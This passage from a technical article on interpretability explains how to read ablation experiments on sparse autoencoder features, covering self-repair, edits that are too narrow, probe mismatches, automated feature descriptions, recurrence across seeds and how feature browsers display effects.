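Suppose two active features contribute a = 1 and b = 1, and the later layers compute min(1, a + b). Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Ablating the features one at a time would therefore make both look useless. The gradient estimate is also zero for both, whatever the output measure, because the slope of min(1, a + b) is zero when a + b is 2.

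In this example, the second feature does the same thing before and after the ablation. In other cases, the ablation changes what a later part of the model does. A dormant backup is inactive until the feature is ablated, then replaces it. A counterweight normally cancels part of the feature's contribution and stops when the feature is ablated. The table gives the change in output for a simple version of each.

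| Arrangement | Remove the feature | Remove both parts | Remove the feature and hold the other part fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant pair: min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Dormant backup: a + b, with a = 1 and b = max(0, 1 − a) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Counterweight: a + c, with a = 2 and c = −a/2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Removing both parts exposes the redundant pair and the backup. Holding the second part at its original value shows whether it responded to the ablation. In the counterweight case, the feature adds 2 but the model normally cancels half of it, so the ordinary ablation effect of −1 is already a fair measure of how much the output depends on the feature.

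Ablating every combination of features is rarely practical, since 300 active features on one token already form 44,850 pairs. The first candidates for joint ablation are features with nearly the same decoder direction and features that are active on the same tokens. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, compared hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest share of the total activation were more likely to have near-duplicates. Researchers are likely to test these strong features first.

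A joint ablation needs control groups of the same size. Hoang and colleagues cut accuracy to 18.4% by removing nine features together, while removing matched controls left it at 93.6%. Across all the feature sets they tested, the drop in accuracy ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. Larger groups don't always have larger effects, because some features push the output in opposite directions. In an experiment on true and false statements, Tiwari and colleagues changed up to 31% of the model's answers by removing 96 features, but only 10% by removing 126.

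*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find backups that takes less computation than trying every pair. The method removes the part under test, ablates every other candidate in turn, and compares each effect with that of the same ablation in the intact model. Ablating a backup has a larger effect when the first part is missing. In the table's second row, ablating b changes nothing while a is present but lowers the output by 1 when a is gone.

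Gong and colleagues tested this on attention heads in GPT-2 small, using indirect object identification, the name-completion task that Khera also used. Much of the signal for the correct name comes from three heads. Removing all three lowered the logit difference between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads made up for most of the loss. Holding those eight at their original outputs lowered the difference by a further 0.57. In random pairings of a known backup with another head, their method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

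Earlier studies had found this kind of self-repair. McGrath and colleagues described it in the language model Chinchilla 7B in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to layer normalisation, which rescales what remains after an ablation, and part to neurons that normally oppose the removed component. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

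Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair comes from components that were already counteracting the ablated signal and do so less as it weakens. They gave four language models true and false statements and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of its true-or-false verdict. They then weakened those neurons' signal in steps. Of the 81 later components they studied, 52 pushed more towards the correct verdict as the signal weakened, roughly in proportion to the loss. A backup that switches on only after a large loss would have shown no change at first. The components were chosen for their links to words about truth, so they may not be typical, and the experiment covers only one task.

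The two accounts are more similar than they sound. The eight backup heads that Gong and colleagues call dormant already added 0.57 to the logit difference before the ablation, and 1.68 after it. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten attention heads one at a time, backup heads contributed more, and heads that suppress the copied token gradually stopped doing so.

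These experiments removed attention heads or changed neurons, so they don't show how often self-repair hides the effect of ablating an SAE feature. The rank recovery of LlamaScope features doesn't show this either, because Cho and colleagues measured it before any later layer had run. For a feature that matters to an argument, the ablation is worth repeating with the later layers' responses held fixed.

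### The edit is too narrow

An ablation can also have little effect because it leaves most of the feature in place. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied an image classifier that recognises 70 families of aircraft. The SAE reads the classifier's last set of activation vectors, one for each of 49 locations in the image. Sharma picked eight features that seemed to respond to parts such as landing gear and cabin windows, and tested each on the 50 image patches where it was most active.

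Removing a feature at its most active location lowered the logit of the correct class by only 0.007 on average. Removing it at all 49 locations lowered the logit by 0.098, about 14 times as much. An increase this large shows that the single-location edit was too narrow. The classifier averages the 49 vectors right after the SAE's layer, so an edit at one location shrinks to a forty-ninth of its size before it reaches the output.

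Even the wider edit never changed the predicted class. By contrast, blurring a patch and its neighbours in the image lowered the correct logit by 4.5, while blurring a random region of the same kind lowered it by 1.1. The classifier relies on those parts of the image, but blurring them changes many features at once. Sharma suggests removing groups of related features next, to show whether the effects are still weak because features are redundant.

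In language models, the equivalent mistake is to edit only one token when the feature is active on several, or to edit a token after attention has copied its information elsewhere, as happens with first-letter information in Gemma-2-2B. The remedy is to edit every token and, if the effect is still small, repeat the test with an SAE from an earlier layer.

### A probe can read the information but the model does not use it

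A linear probe can often detect a concept in a model's activations even if the later layers don't use it. The information may be left over from an earlier step, or it may accompany something else that the model does use. A feature for such a concept would activate where the concept appears and have an accurate label, but ablating it would change the probe's output but not the model's answer.

Tiwari and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with a probe that classifies statements as true or false. They told the model to answer deceptively and removed different sets of 16 features. The first set contained the features whose directions were most similar to the probe's. The second contained features that ranked highly both on similarity to the probe and on the gradient of the model's answer.

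| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| High on both similarity and gradient | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features most similar to the probe shifted the probe's reading about three times as much as removing the second set did, but changed only half as many answers. A smaller edit can't explain the smaller effect on answers, because removing these features took away 13.9% of the activation vector's length, compared with 5.7% for the second set. The model still uses some of them, since removing them changed 6.1% of answers, well above the 0.8% for the random sets.

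Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model does use the concept. Tiwari and colleagues then chose 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's reading, based on both their direction and how active they were. Removing these features changed 17.6% of answers, nearly as many. Only 3 of them were in the first set, the 16 features most similar to the probe. The first set was therefore a poor choice for this concept, and a weak result for one set of features should not count as evidence that the model doesn't use a concept.

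When a feature has little effect, removing the concept's whole direction is a useful next test. For a direction w of length 1, the edit is

x − (x · w)w

on every token. It also removes any part of the concept that lies in other features or in the reconstruction error. If the probe's reading changes and the answers don't, the information along that direction is probably unused for this task. If the answers do change, the result says less about the single feature, since the edit removed more than that feature's contribution.

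### When it is justified to say that the model does not use the feature

In the example with min(1, a + b), the model uses both features but doesn't need either one while the other is present. An ordinary ablation with no effect is therefore evidence only that the model doesn't need the feature on the texts tested. Testing more texts in the same way may not show whether the feature is irrelevant. Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact model.

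To claim that the model doesn't use the feature, the researcher has to show that the feature was active, edit every token where it was active, and find no effect even after removing its likely substitutes or holding later responses fixed. The measure should include the whole output distribution. It also helps to check that the same test can detect a direction known to matter.

A high p-value is not enough to show that an effect is negligible, because it may only mean that there were too few texts. It is better to decide in advance how small a change in the loss would be negligible, such as 0.01. An average rise of 0.001 with a 95% interval from −0.003 to 0.005 would then justify calling the effect negligible. An interval from −0.05 to 0.07 would not, even though it also includes zero.

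The claim still applies only to the kinds of text and the substitutes the researcher tested. A feature for a rare programming language may do nothing in news articles but be essential in code. A justified statement would be "on 400 Python files where this feature was active, removing it alone or with its five closest neighbours changed the loss by less than 0.01".

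## Whether the effect fits the feature's description and recurs

A large ablation effect supports a feature's description only if the effect fits that description. The fit should also hold on texts and in SAEs other than those where the researcher first noticed the effect.

### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues studied both when one feature of their one-layer model is active and how it changes the text the model writes. The feature is active on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which all use Arabic script. To measure how reliably it responds to the script, they scored each token by the logarithm of the ratio of its estimated probability in Arabic-script text to its probability in all the training data. A program can compute this score because Unicode, the standard that numbers characters, gives the script its own ranges.

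Tokens in Arabic script make up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The weak activations matter less because, in this model, a feature's effect on the logits grows roughly in proportion to its activation.

The feature also misses some Arabic text. In a random sample, it was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another feature was active in exactly those places. The model often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and the feature is usually active only on the second. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the Arabic score was 0.74.

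The feature's effects fit these details. Its highest logit weights include the two tokens that most often begin an Arabic character, so when the feature is active at the end of one character, it promotes the start of the next. This makes "the end of an Arabic-script character" a more exact description than "Arabic script".

Ablating the feature makes Arabic-script tokens less likely and punctuation shared with other scripts more likely. The same pattern appeared, with smaller changes, in texts where the feature was about half as active. The researchers also tried steering, which raises a feature's activation instead of removing it. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed activation, the model produced text that fit the feature's label.

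A one-layer model makes this kind of agreement easier to find, because no later layers can compensate for the edit or carry its effects to other tokens. The logits are also nearly a linear function of the feature's activation, so lowering the activation from 5 to 0 has nearly the opposite effect of raising it from 0 to 5. The logit weights predict both effects. Bricken and colleagues also say they picked features whose contexts are easy to define. A program can recognise Arabic script but would struggle to recognise text about fantasy games.

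Effects can also explain an activation that looks like a mistake. Another feature in the same model is active on DNA sequences and on the end of the prefix "5'-", which is not DNA. This prefix normally comes just before a DNA sequence, and ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed. The activation was therefore useful, and the program that checked for DNA was too strict.

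### Testing descriptions automatically

Nobody can inspect thousands of features this closely, so Bricken and colleagues also had a language model, Claude, write a description of each feature from examples of its activations. To test the description, Claude then used it to judge whether the feature should make a given token more likely to come next. Half of the tokens came from the top of the feature's logit weights and half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons.

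This is good evidence that activations and effects tend to match, because the descriptions came from activations alone. But the test used logit weights, which are a much poorer guide to effects in a deeper model. The average was also only 74%, so many features could still have descriptions that give little information about what they promote.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested descriptions on deeper models by steering. For each feature and two random ones, they had the model continue three short prompts at four steering strengths, giving 12 texts per feature. To keep the comparison fair, they set the strengths so that steering each feature changed the next-token probabilities by the same KL divergence. A second language model then read the description and chose which of the three sets of texts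 matched it, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

One study compared three ways of writing a feature's description. The usual way starts from the texts on which the feature is most active. "VocabProj" starts from the tokens at the top and bottom of the feature's logit weights. "TokenChange" raises the feature's activation on 32 random pieces of text and starts from the tokens whose logits change most. For features in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, descriptions from activating texts led to the right choice 49% of the time, those from VocabProj 57%, and those from TokenChange 55%. The best combinations reached about 66%.

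Guessing inflates these percentages. If the judge guesses at random whenever it can't tell, a score of 49% means that it recognised only about 24% of the features, and 66% means about half. The test is also noisy, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge, and it measures the effects of steering rather than ablation. A similar test for ablation could show the judge the tokens that became less probable when the researcher removed the feature.

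A description can be correct even when a feature's activations and effects don't match. One feature studied by Gur-Arieh and colleagues is active on text about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words about war. Only the two descriptions together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared activation-based and VocabProj descriptions for 100 features by hand. The two were similar for 41% of the features, and for 23% the VocabProj description was a broader version of the other. For another 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear relation. All of these descriptions had passed the automatic tests, so agreement is probably lower among features in general.

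Output descriptions can also help find text that activates a feature when none is known. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took Gemma-2-2B features that Neuronpedia listed as never active and built prompts from the tokens those features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of such features in the residual stream and 9% of those in the layers' neuron outputs, so a feature that looks dead may activate on different text.

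The same idea works for images. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a method that feeds a blank white image to a vision model, steers one feature, and has a language model describe the image. The blank image contains almost no information, so the description has to come from the feature. This shows what the feature adds, but not which real images activate it.

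A description can also pass a test by being vague. "Words in a sentence" would fit the Arabic-script feature and thousands of others. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends testing descriptions on new examples, including ones that nearly fit. It also discusses checking whether the same description fits unrelated features.

### Descriptions from the weights

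Liu and Deng describe features without running text through the model or using a language model to write the descriptions. They compare a feature's encoder weights with the model's input embeddings to find tokens that tend to activate it. They compare its decoder direction with the output weights to find tokens it promotes. They call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on few tokens. Judged by the tokens they promote, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models and a fifth of those in Llama-3.1-8B met all three criteria. These shares depend on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer in each model.

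They checked these predictions by ablating up to 100 semantic features in each of 16 layers and measuring the logit of the token each feature most promotes. As a control for each one, they also ablated a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length. Ablating the semantic feature changed the logit more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

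The gap is large, but these controls have the same weakness as those of Cho and colleagues. There was no particular reason to expect them to affect the measured token. Similar decoder lengths also don't guarantee edits of similar size, because the size of the removed vector depends on the activation too. The test used only the text on which each semantic feature was most active, so it doesn't show whether the effect is similar on ordinary text.

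Liu and Deng also found features that act through attention. From the weights, they predicted which features would change where the next layer's heads attend, or which tokens those heads copy from. Ablating the features that should direct a head's attention changed that attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating their controls. For features that should attract attention, the median was 9 to 37 times as much. The list of tokens such a feature promotes may be meaningless even though the feature has a clear function.

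In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features promote a coherent group of output tokens, but many respond to a coherent group of input tokens. An automatic test based on promoted tokens would therefore reject most early-layer features, whatever the model uses them for.

### Whether the effect is the same in different contexts

In the one-layer model, removing a feature changes the logits in nearly the same direction every time, so one description can cover all its effects. In July 2026 Hoang and colleagues tested how often this is true in a deeper model, using a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They took features from three SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and ablated each feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active. For each context they recorded the change in every logit as one long vector and divided it by its length, which leaves only its direction, v. The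 mean pairwise similarity of n such directions is

C = (1 / (n(n − 1))) Σ v_i · v_k

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different contexts. If every ablation changes the logits in the same direction, C is 1. If the directions are unrelated, C is near zero.

A low value of C has several possible causes. Suppose two effects have the direction (1, 0) and two have (−1, 0). Of the six pairs, two have a similarity of 1 and four have a similarity of −1, so C is −1/3. Yet all four effects lie on one line, and the feature may promote a token in some contexts and suppress it in others. Hoang and colleagues therefore also check whether the effects point in opposite directions along one line, form several separate clusters, or vary within a space of a few dimensions.

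They expected the results to depend on what a feature does. A "value-like" feature carries fixed information, such as the country a city is in. A "pointer-like" feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying an earlier word. Copying "apple" and copying "car" require raising different logits, so a feature that helps with copying need not promote the same tokens every time.

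They looked for value-like features with RAVEL's test of editing a city's country. They looked for pointer-like features with four tasks that depend on the prompt: copying a sequence, matching trigger words to labels, applying made-up rules, and translating words. Translation is a mixed case because it also needs stored knowledge. The table shows the shape of the effects for features with enough data. The pointer-like column combines all three SAEs and counts a feature once for each task it was selected on.

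| Shape of the effects | Value-like, ReLU (7,715) | Value-like, TopK (1,167) | Value-like, Matryoshka (1,750) | Pointer-like (239) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Opposite directions or separate clusters | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| A few dimensions | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% | 1.3% |
| Diffuse | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| No shape supported | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% | 66.5% |

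Effects that follow a single direction are rare everywhere, and only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features have one. Value-like features have more orderly effects than pointer-like ones, but their effects usually spread over several directions. For example, removing a feature for France might promote other countries in one sentence and another language in the next.

Single directions are rare partly because of the method. The RAVEL procedure selected 12,900 features from the ReLU SAE, and many of them may have tiny effects. Dividing each effect by its length gives a tiny, noisy effect as much weight as a large one, which makes the directions look less consistent. The method also compares raw logits, so it counts shifts that are the same for every token. Anyone who adapts it for a browser should subtract the average change first and leave out effects too small to distinguish from noise.

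A scattered effect can still be important. Removing nine TopK features together cut accuracy on the trigger-word task to 18.4%. All nine are pointer-like, and none has a single effect direction. Five had no supported shape, three were diffuse, and one had effects in a few dimensions.

Removing the selected sets hurt performance more than removing 20 matched control sets did on average, in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. The gap was smallest for copying with the ReLU SAE, where accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the controls.

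These results suggest that the sets play a role, but they don't show that each feature is necessary or specific to one task. Four of the five TopK features selected for copying are also among the nine selected for trigger words, so a label such as "trigger-word matching" would be too narrow for those four. They may support a more general operation, such as finding the part of the prompt that determines the answer.

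For a pointer-like feature, it makes more sense to measure the correct answer's logit on each prompt, relative to the other possible answers, than to test a fixed list of promoted tokens. If ablation lowers this relative logit whether the answer is "apple" or "car", the effect is consistent even though the affected token changes.

### Why ablation and steering can disagree

Ablating a feature where it is naturally active tests whether the model depends on it there. Steering tests what the model does when the activation is higher than usual, often on text where the feature would otherwise be inactive. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* distinguishes between a feature that predicts sentiment, one that can steer it, and one that the model itself uses to decide sentiment.

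Ablation and steering can disagree because later layers are not linear. Suppose a feature's activation f is naturally 2 and a later layer computes max(0, f − 3). Ablation sets f to 0 and leaves the result at 0, but steering f to 10 raises the result to 7. If the layer instead computes min(f, 2), ablation lowers the result from 2 to 0, and steering f to 10 changes nothing. A feature can therefore be good for steering but unused on ordinary text, or the reverse.

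In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found a related split between input features, which mainly capture what is in the text, and output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. They defined a score for each, based on the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights for the feature. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20.

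For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and added ten times the largest activation on that prompt to the feature. They then took the best-ranked token on the list and calculated

(1 − r/V) p

where r is the token's rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The score is the increase in this quantity. For a token near the top of the ranking, the factor in brackets is almost 1, so the score is close to the increase in the token's probability.

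One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering had no useful effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its top tokens are forms of "hair". Steering it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

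The "primary" feature failed the output test, but its effect makes sense. The model wrote "school" because it behaved as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature's top tokens are all forms of "primary", so "school" couldn't count towards the output score. Ablating the same feature after the word "primary" might well make "school" less probable. A low output score is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a feature.

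Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the layers typically had high input scores, and features in the last third typically had high output scores. Few features scored highly on both, and those that did often promoted a word that commonly follows their main word. For instance, steering a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

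Choosing features by output score improved steering on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over earlier results for SAEs, but their features already scored higher than those results before any filtering, so the filter accounts for only part of the gain. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the benchmark score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another, increases of about 86% and 21%. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both layers.

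More recent work also found that activations are a poor basis for choosing features to steer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best approach across several steering methods and tasks. Features whose directions were similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, so having the top score does not single out a feature as the right one.

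### Whether the effect recurs in another SAE

In Bricken and colleagues' second model, the matching Arabic-script feature's activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's, and its ablation effects were also consistent with Arabic script. This is strong evidence that the feature is not an accident of one training run, since both the model and the SAE were new. But this is one carefully chosen feature, and the researchers compared the ablation effects by eye.

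In November 2026, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* quantified the effects in a larger test. It used two models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into one vector per patch, and retrained only the SAE. In each of three settings, it trained five SAEs from different random seeds and sampled 128 features from each. It paired each feature with one in each of the other four SAEs by the similarity of their decoder directions, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

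For every pair, the experiment ablated each feature separately on the same 500 images and compared the changes in the model's output. If δ is the change from ablating the original feature and δ′ the change from ablating its match, the error is

Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over the images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the effects is at most half the size of the original effect. An effect in the right direction but half the size gives exactly 0.25 and just passes. An effect of the right size passes if its direction is within about 29 degrees of the original. If ablating the match does nothing, the error is 1.

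| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

The order of the settings doesn't depend on choosing 0.25 as the limit. With a limit of 0.1, the share for layer 6 of DINOv2 falls to 7.5%, and with 0.5 it rises to 16.3%. For the smaller SAEs on layer 11, the shares at these two limits are 61.1% and 74.9%.

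In an earlier trial on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features, 41% of pairs passed. Moving to layer 6 lowered the share to 12%, and halving the number of features raised it to 70%, while switching to SigLIP made almost no difference. The layer 6 SAEs also had by far the most active features per patch, about 552, so the low share there may be due to the SAEs' density as much as to the layer.

Only one pair passed across all the controls, so a lenient test does not explain these passes. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions fixed during training. None of 4,608 pairs passed when the matches among trained features were shuffled. One of 5,120 pairs passed when the SAEs were trained on random vectors with the same overall statistics as real activations.

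Pairs of features with similar decoder directions could still fail. One check used a copy of each SAE with the encoder weights shuffled among the features and the decoder directions unchanged. The matched features had identical decoder directions but were active on different patches, and none of the 640 pairs in each setting passed. Among real pairs in layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 with similar encoder and decoder directions failed.

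The failures might also occur because the second SAE splits one feature into several. In the layer 11 setting with smaller SAEs, replacing each single match with a combination of up to eight features raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,795. Using a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE raised it only to 1,852. Most features that failed therefore had no good substitute, even when features were combined.

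A recurring effect doesn't validate a feature's label, because a researcher can misname the same feature in two SAEs. The study also tried to test whether matched features kept the same name, using outlines of everyday objects in the images. More than nine in ten features didn't correspond to any single object category, so there were too few names to compare. The study doesn't cover language models, where Delisle and Tan found that features with large effects can be especially unlikely to recur.

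Someone who wants to check recurrence for many features can avoid most of the ablations. The study compared the vectors that the two features add at the SAE's layer and predicted a pass if they differed by no more than the same limit of 0.25. This prediction was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. In layer 6 of DINOv2, the comparison took 0.01 seconds per pair, while running the later layers took 1.08 seconds. But one pair looked similar at the SAE's layer, with an error of 0.18, and only running the later layers revealed an error of 0.45 at the output on images not used to select the pair.

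## What to show on a feature's page

A feature's page should let readers check the feature's description against its activations and its measured effects. The browser that Bricken and colleagues published with their 2023 article does this, and several later tools copy its layout. But details such as which texts come first and what a red line means can still mislead readers.

### The 2023 interface

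Most of a feature's page shows short texts on which the feature is active. An orange background marks the tokens where it is active, and a coloured underline shows how ablating the feature changed the model's prediction of a token. The page groups the texts by activation strength, starting with the strongest.

A histogram shows how often each activation strength occurs. If weak activations far outnumber strong ones, the histogram can make a feature look less specific than it is, so Bricken and colleagues also plot the activations weighted by their strength. Suppose a feature has activation 1 on 900 tokens and activation 9 on 100. The weak activations make up 90% of the ordinary histogram but only half of the weighted one, because the activations in each group add up to 900. The weighted plot is a better guide to what affects the output, at least in a one-layer model.

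The page also lists the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses, based on the logit weights. A histogram of the weights for the whole vocabulary shows whether the listed tokens' weights are far from the rest. Bricken and colleagues' histograms leave out tokens that the model almost never encounters.

Readers can search the features and sort them by measures such as maximum activation, or put them in random order. Random order gives a fairer impression of the SAE, including its failures, because sorting by a measure of importance puts the most striking features first. Of the 4,096 features in the main SAE, 168 were active on none of 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million. These are about one feature in nine, so a browser that includes them should mark them as dead or extremely rare.

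A second view starts from a text instead of a feature. For each of 25 texts, it shows every feature active on each token. This helps explain gaps in a feature's activations, such as at the prefix "al-" in Arabic text, where a different feature is active.

### What later browsers show

The open-source library sae_vis, which McDougall (2024) documents in *SAE Visualizer*, reproduces both views. Since version 0.3.0, hovering over a token has shown the true effect of ablating the feature on the probability of the correct token. In the view that starts from a text, readers can choose a token and a measure to see which features score highest, according to the library's announcement, *SAE-VIS*. Ablation effect would be a good measure to offer there, because the most active features are often not the ones that affect a prediction most.

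A browser that sorts all of an SAE's features by effect should offer two orders under different names, one by effect where the feature is active and one by average effect over all tokens. The library's author notes in *intro to superposition and sparse autoencoders colab* that the visualiser shows effects on the loss but not a feature's overall importance, which would be the average amount by which it reduces the loss. The two measures can give opposite rankings. Suppose one feature reduces the loss by 0.5 on one token in 100,000, and another reduces it by 0.01 on one token in 100. The first has 50 times as large an effect where it is active, but the second reduces the average loss by 20 times as much.

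*SAEDashboard* (2024), Decode Research's adaptation of sae_vis, can generate data for Neuronpedia. Its documentation mentions activations, logits and correlations, but not ablation effects. Neuronpedia's guide, *SAE Features*, lists a feature's statistics, positive and negative logits, correlated neurons, top activations and explanations, along with a field for testing the feature on new text. In late November 2026, Neuronpedia's home page described the feature pages in similar terms and offered steering as a separate tool. Neither description includes ablation effects. Steering with a negative strength is not a substitute for ablation, because the reader has to choose how much to subtract.

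The logit lists on a feature's page come from the weights, not from ablation. Neuronpedia shows no known activations for one feature, but its page still lists ten tokens that the feature promotes and ten that it suppresses. Ablating a feature that is never active changes nothing, so ablation could not have produced these lists.

The lists are still useful if readers look at the numbers as well as the tokens. For a feature in layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B-IT, labelled "plotly dash code", Neuronpedia gives two forms of "plotly" weights of 1.13 and 1.12, and the next token 0.70. The suppressed tokens are fragments from several languages, with magnitudes from 0.46 down to 0.38 and no similar gap. The promoted list fits the label, while the suppressed list looks like noise. Neither list shows how much the model's predictions would change without the feature.

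Other tools display relationships that are easy to mistake for ablation effects. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a feature browser for text classifiers. It plots a feature's activation against the model's average probability for each class. One feature is active on sports statistics, and the model gives the sports class a high probability at every activation level. We would expect this for articles about sport whether or not the model uses the feature. Ablating the feature would show whether the probability falls.

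*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lets readers steer a feature and compare the resulting texts. *VisualScratchpad* (2026), an interface for models that take images and text, lets readers select features, sets them to zero by default, and runs the model with that edit. The table compares these tools.

| Browser | Effects estimated from weights | Effects measured by running the edited model |
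|---|---|---|
| 2023 interface, Bricken and colleagues | Promoted and suppressed tokens | Ablation, as underlines on the example texts |
| sae_vis 0.3.0, McDougall | Promoted and suppressed tokens | Ablation, on hovering over a token |
| Neuronpedia | Positive and negative logits | Steering, in a separate tool |
| SAEfarer, Kerrigan and colleagues | None | None |
| ConceptViz, Li and colleagues | Promoted and suppressed words | Steering |
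| *VisualScratchpad* | None described | Ablation or amplification of features the reader selects |

### Activation and effect on the same text

Each token in an example has an activation, which is never negative, and an ablation effect, which can have either sign. One colour of varying strength can show the activation, but the effect needs two, one for each sign. Showing the activation as the token's background and the effect as its underline lets both appear on the same token, which is often necessary. In one short Arabic text, the feature was active on every token, and ablating it changed the prediction of every token.

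The two marks can also fall on different tokens. In the [A][B][C] example from Bricken and colleagues, where the feature is active on B and helps predict C, B has an orange background and C has a blue underline. The table gives an invented example using the sentence "Heat the oven to 180 degrees".

| | A: "to" | B: "180" | C: "degrees" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature activation | 0 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Probability of this token before ablation | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
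| Probability of this token after ablation | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Change in log-likelihood (underline) | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |

The model predicts C from the vector at B, so the display code has to move each effect one token to the right. Without this shift, the underline would fall on B, putting both marks on one token, and readers would wrongly conclude that "180" had become harder to predict.

If an underline marking the effect of ablation appears on the first active token or any earlier token, the code has a bug. A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so ablation cannot change those predictions. The first token of a text usually has no prediction and should have no underline. Each example should continue for at least a few tokens after the activation, because a snippet that ends at the active token cuts off the effect on later tokens.

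In a model with several layers, an underline can result from ablating any earlier activation of the feature, so a good page would let the reader click on one active token and see only the effects of ablating the feature there. An image classifier has no next token to underline, so the page would show the change in class scores beside the image.

### Colours and signs

Bricken and colleagues describe the colours of the underlines inconsistently. In one paragraph, they say blue marks tokens whose predictions the feature helped and red marks those it hurt. In the next paragraph, about an example of the same display, they call the helpful underlines purple and the harmful one orange, though they use blue again in the appendix. Orange is also the background colour for activation, so readers of the second paragraph have to remember two meanings for it.

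The signs of ablation effects cause as much confusion as colours do. In a forum post about an early SAE experiment, the author wrote that blue boxes showed the tokens that ablating a feature promoted most, and red boxes the tokens that ablating it suppressed most. This was backwards, because the blue boxes held the tokens that the feature itself promotes, which ablation makes less likely. The author corrected the sentence after a reader questioned it.

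The same result can have either sign depending on the measure. In the example above, ablation changes the log-likelihood of "degrees" by −0.69 and the loss by +0.69. If the feature promotes "degrees" directly, its logit weight for that token is also positive. These values all indicate that the feature helps the prediction, but showing −0.69 next to a list headed "positive logits" can look like a contradiction.

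Neuronpedia's pages also differ in how they print negative numbers. The page for a feature in Gemma-2-9B-IT lists the most suppressed token with a value of −0.36. The top value under "Negative Logits" is 0.46 for the plotly feature in Gemma 3 and 0.91 for a feature that promotes closing brackets. The values in each list run from largest to smallest, so the newer pages have presumably dropped the minus sign. This is harmless under a clear heading, but anyone who copies the numbers into a spreadsheet could mistake suppressed tokens for promoted ones.

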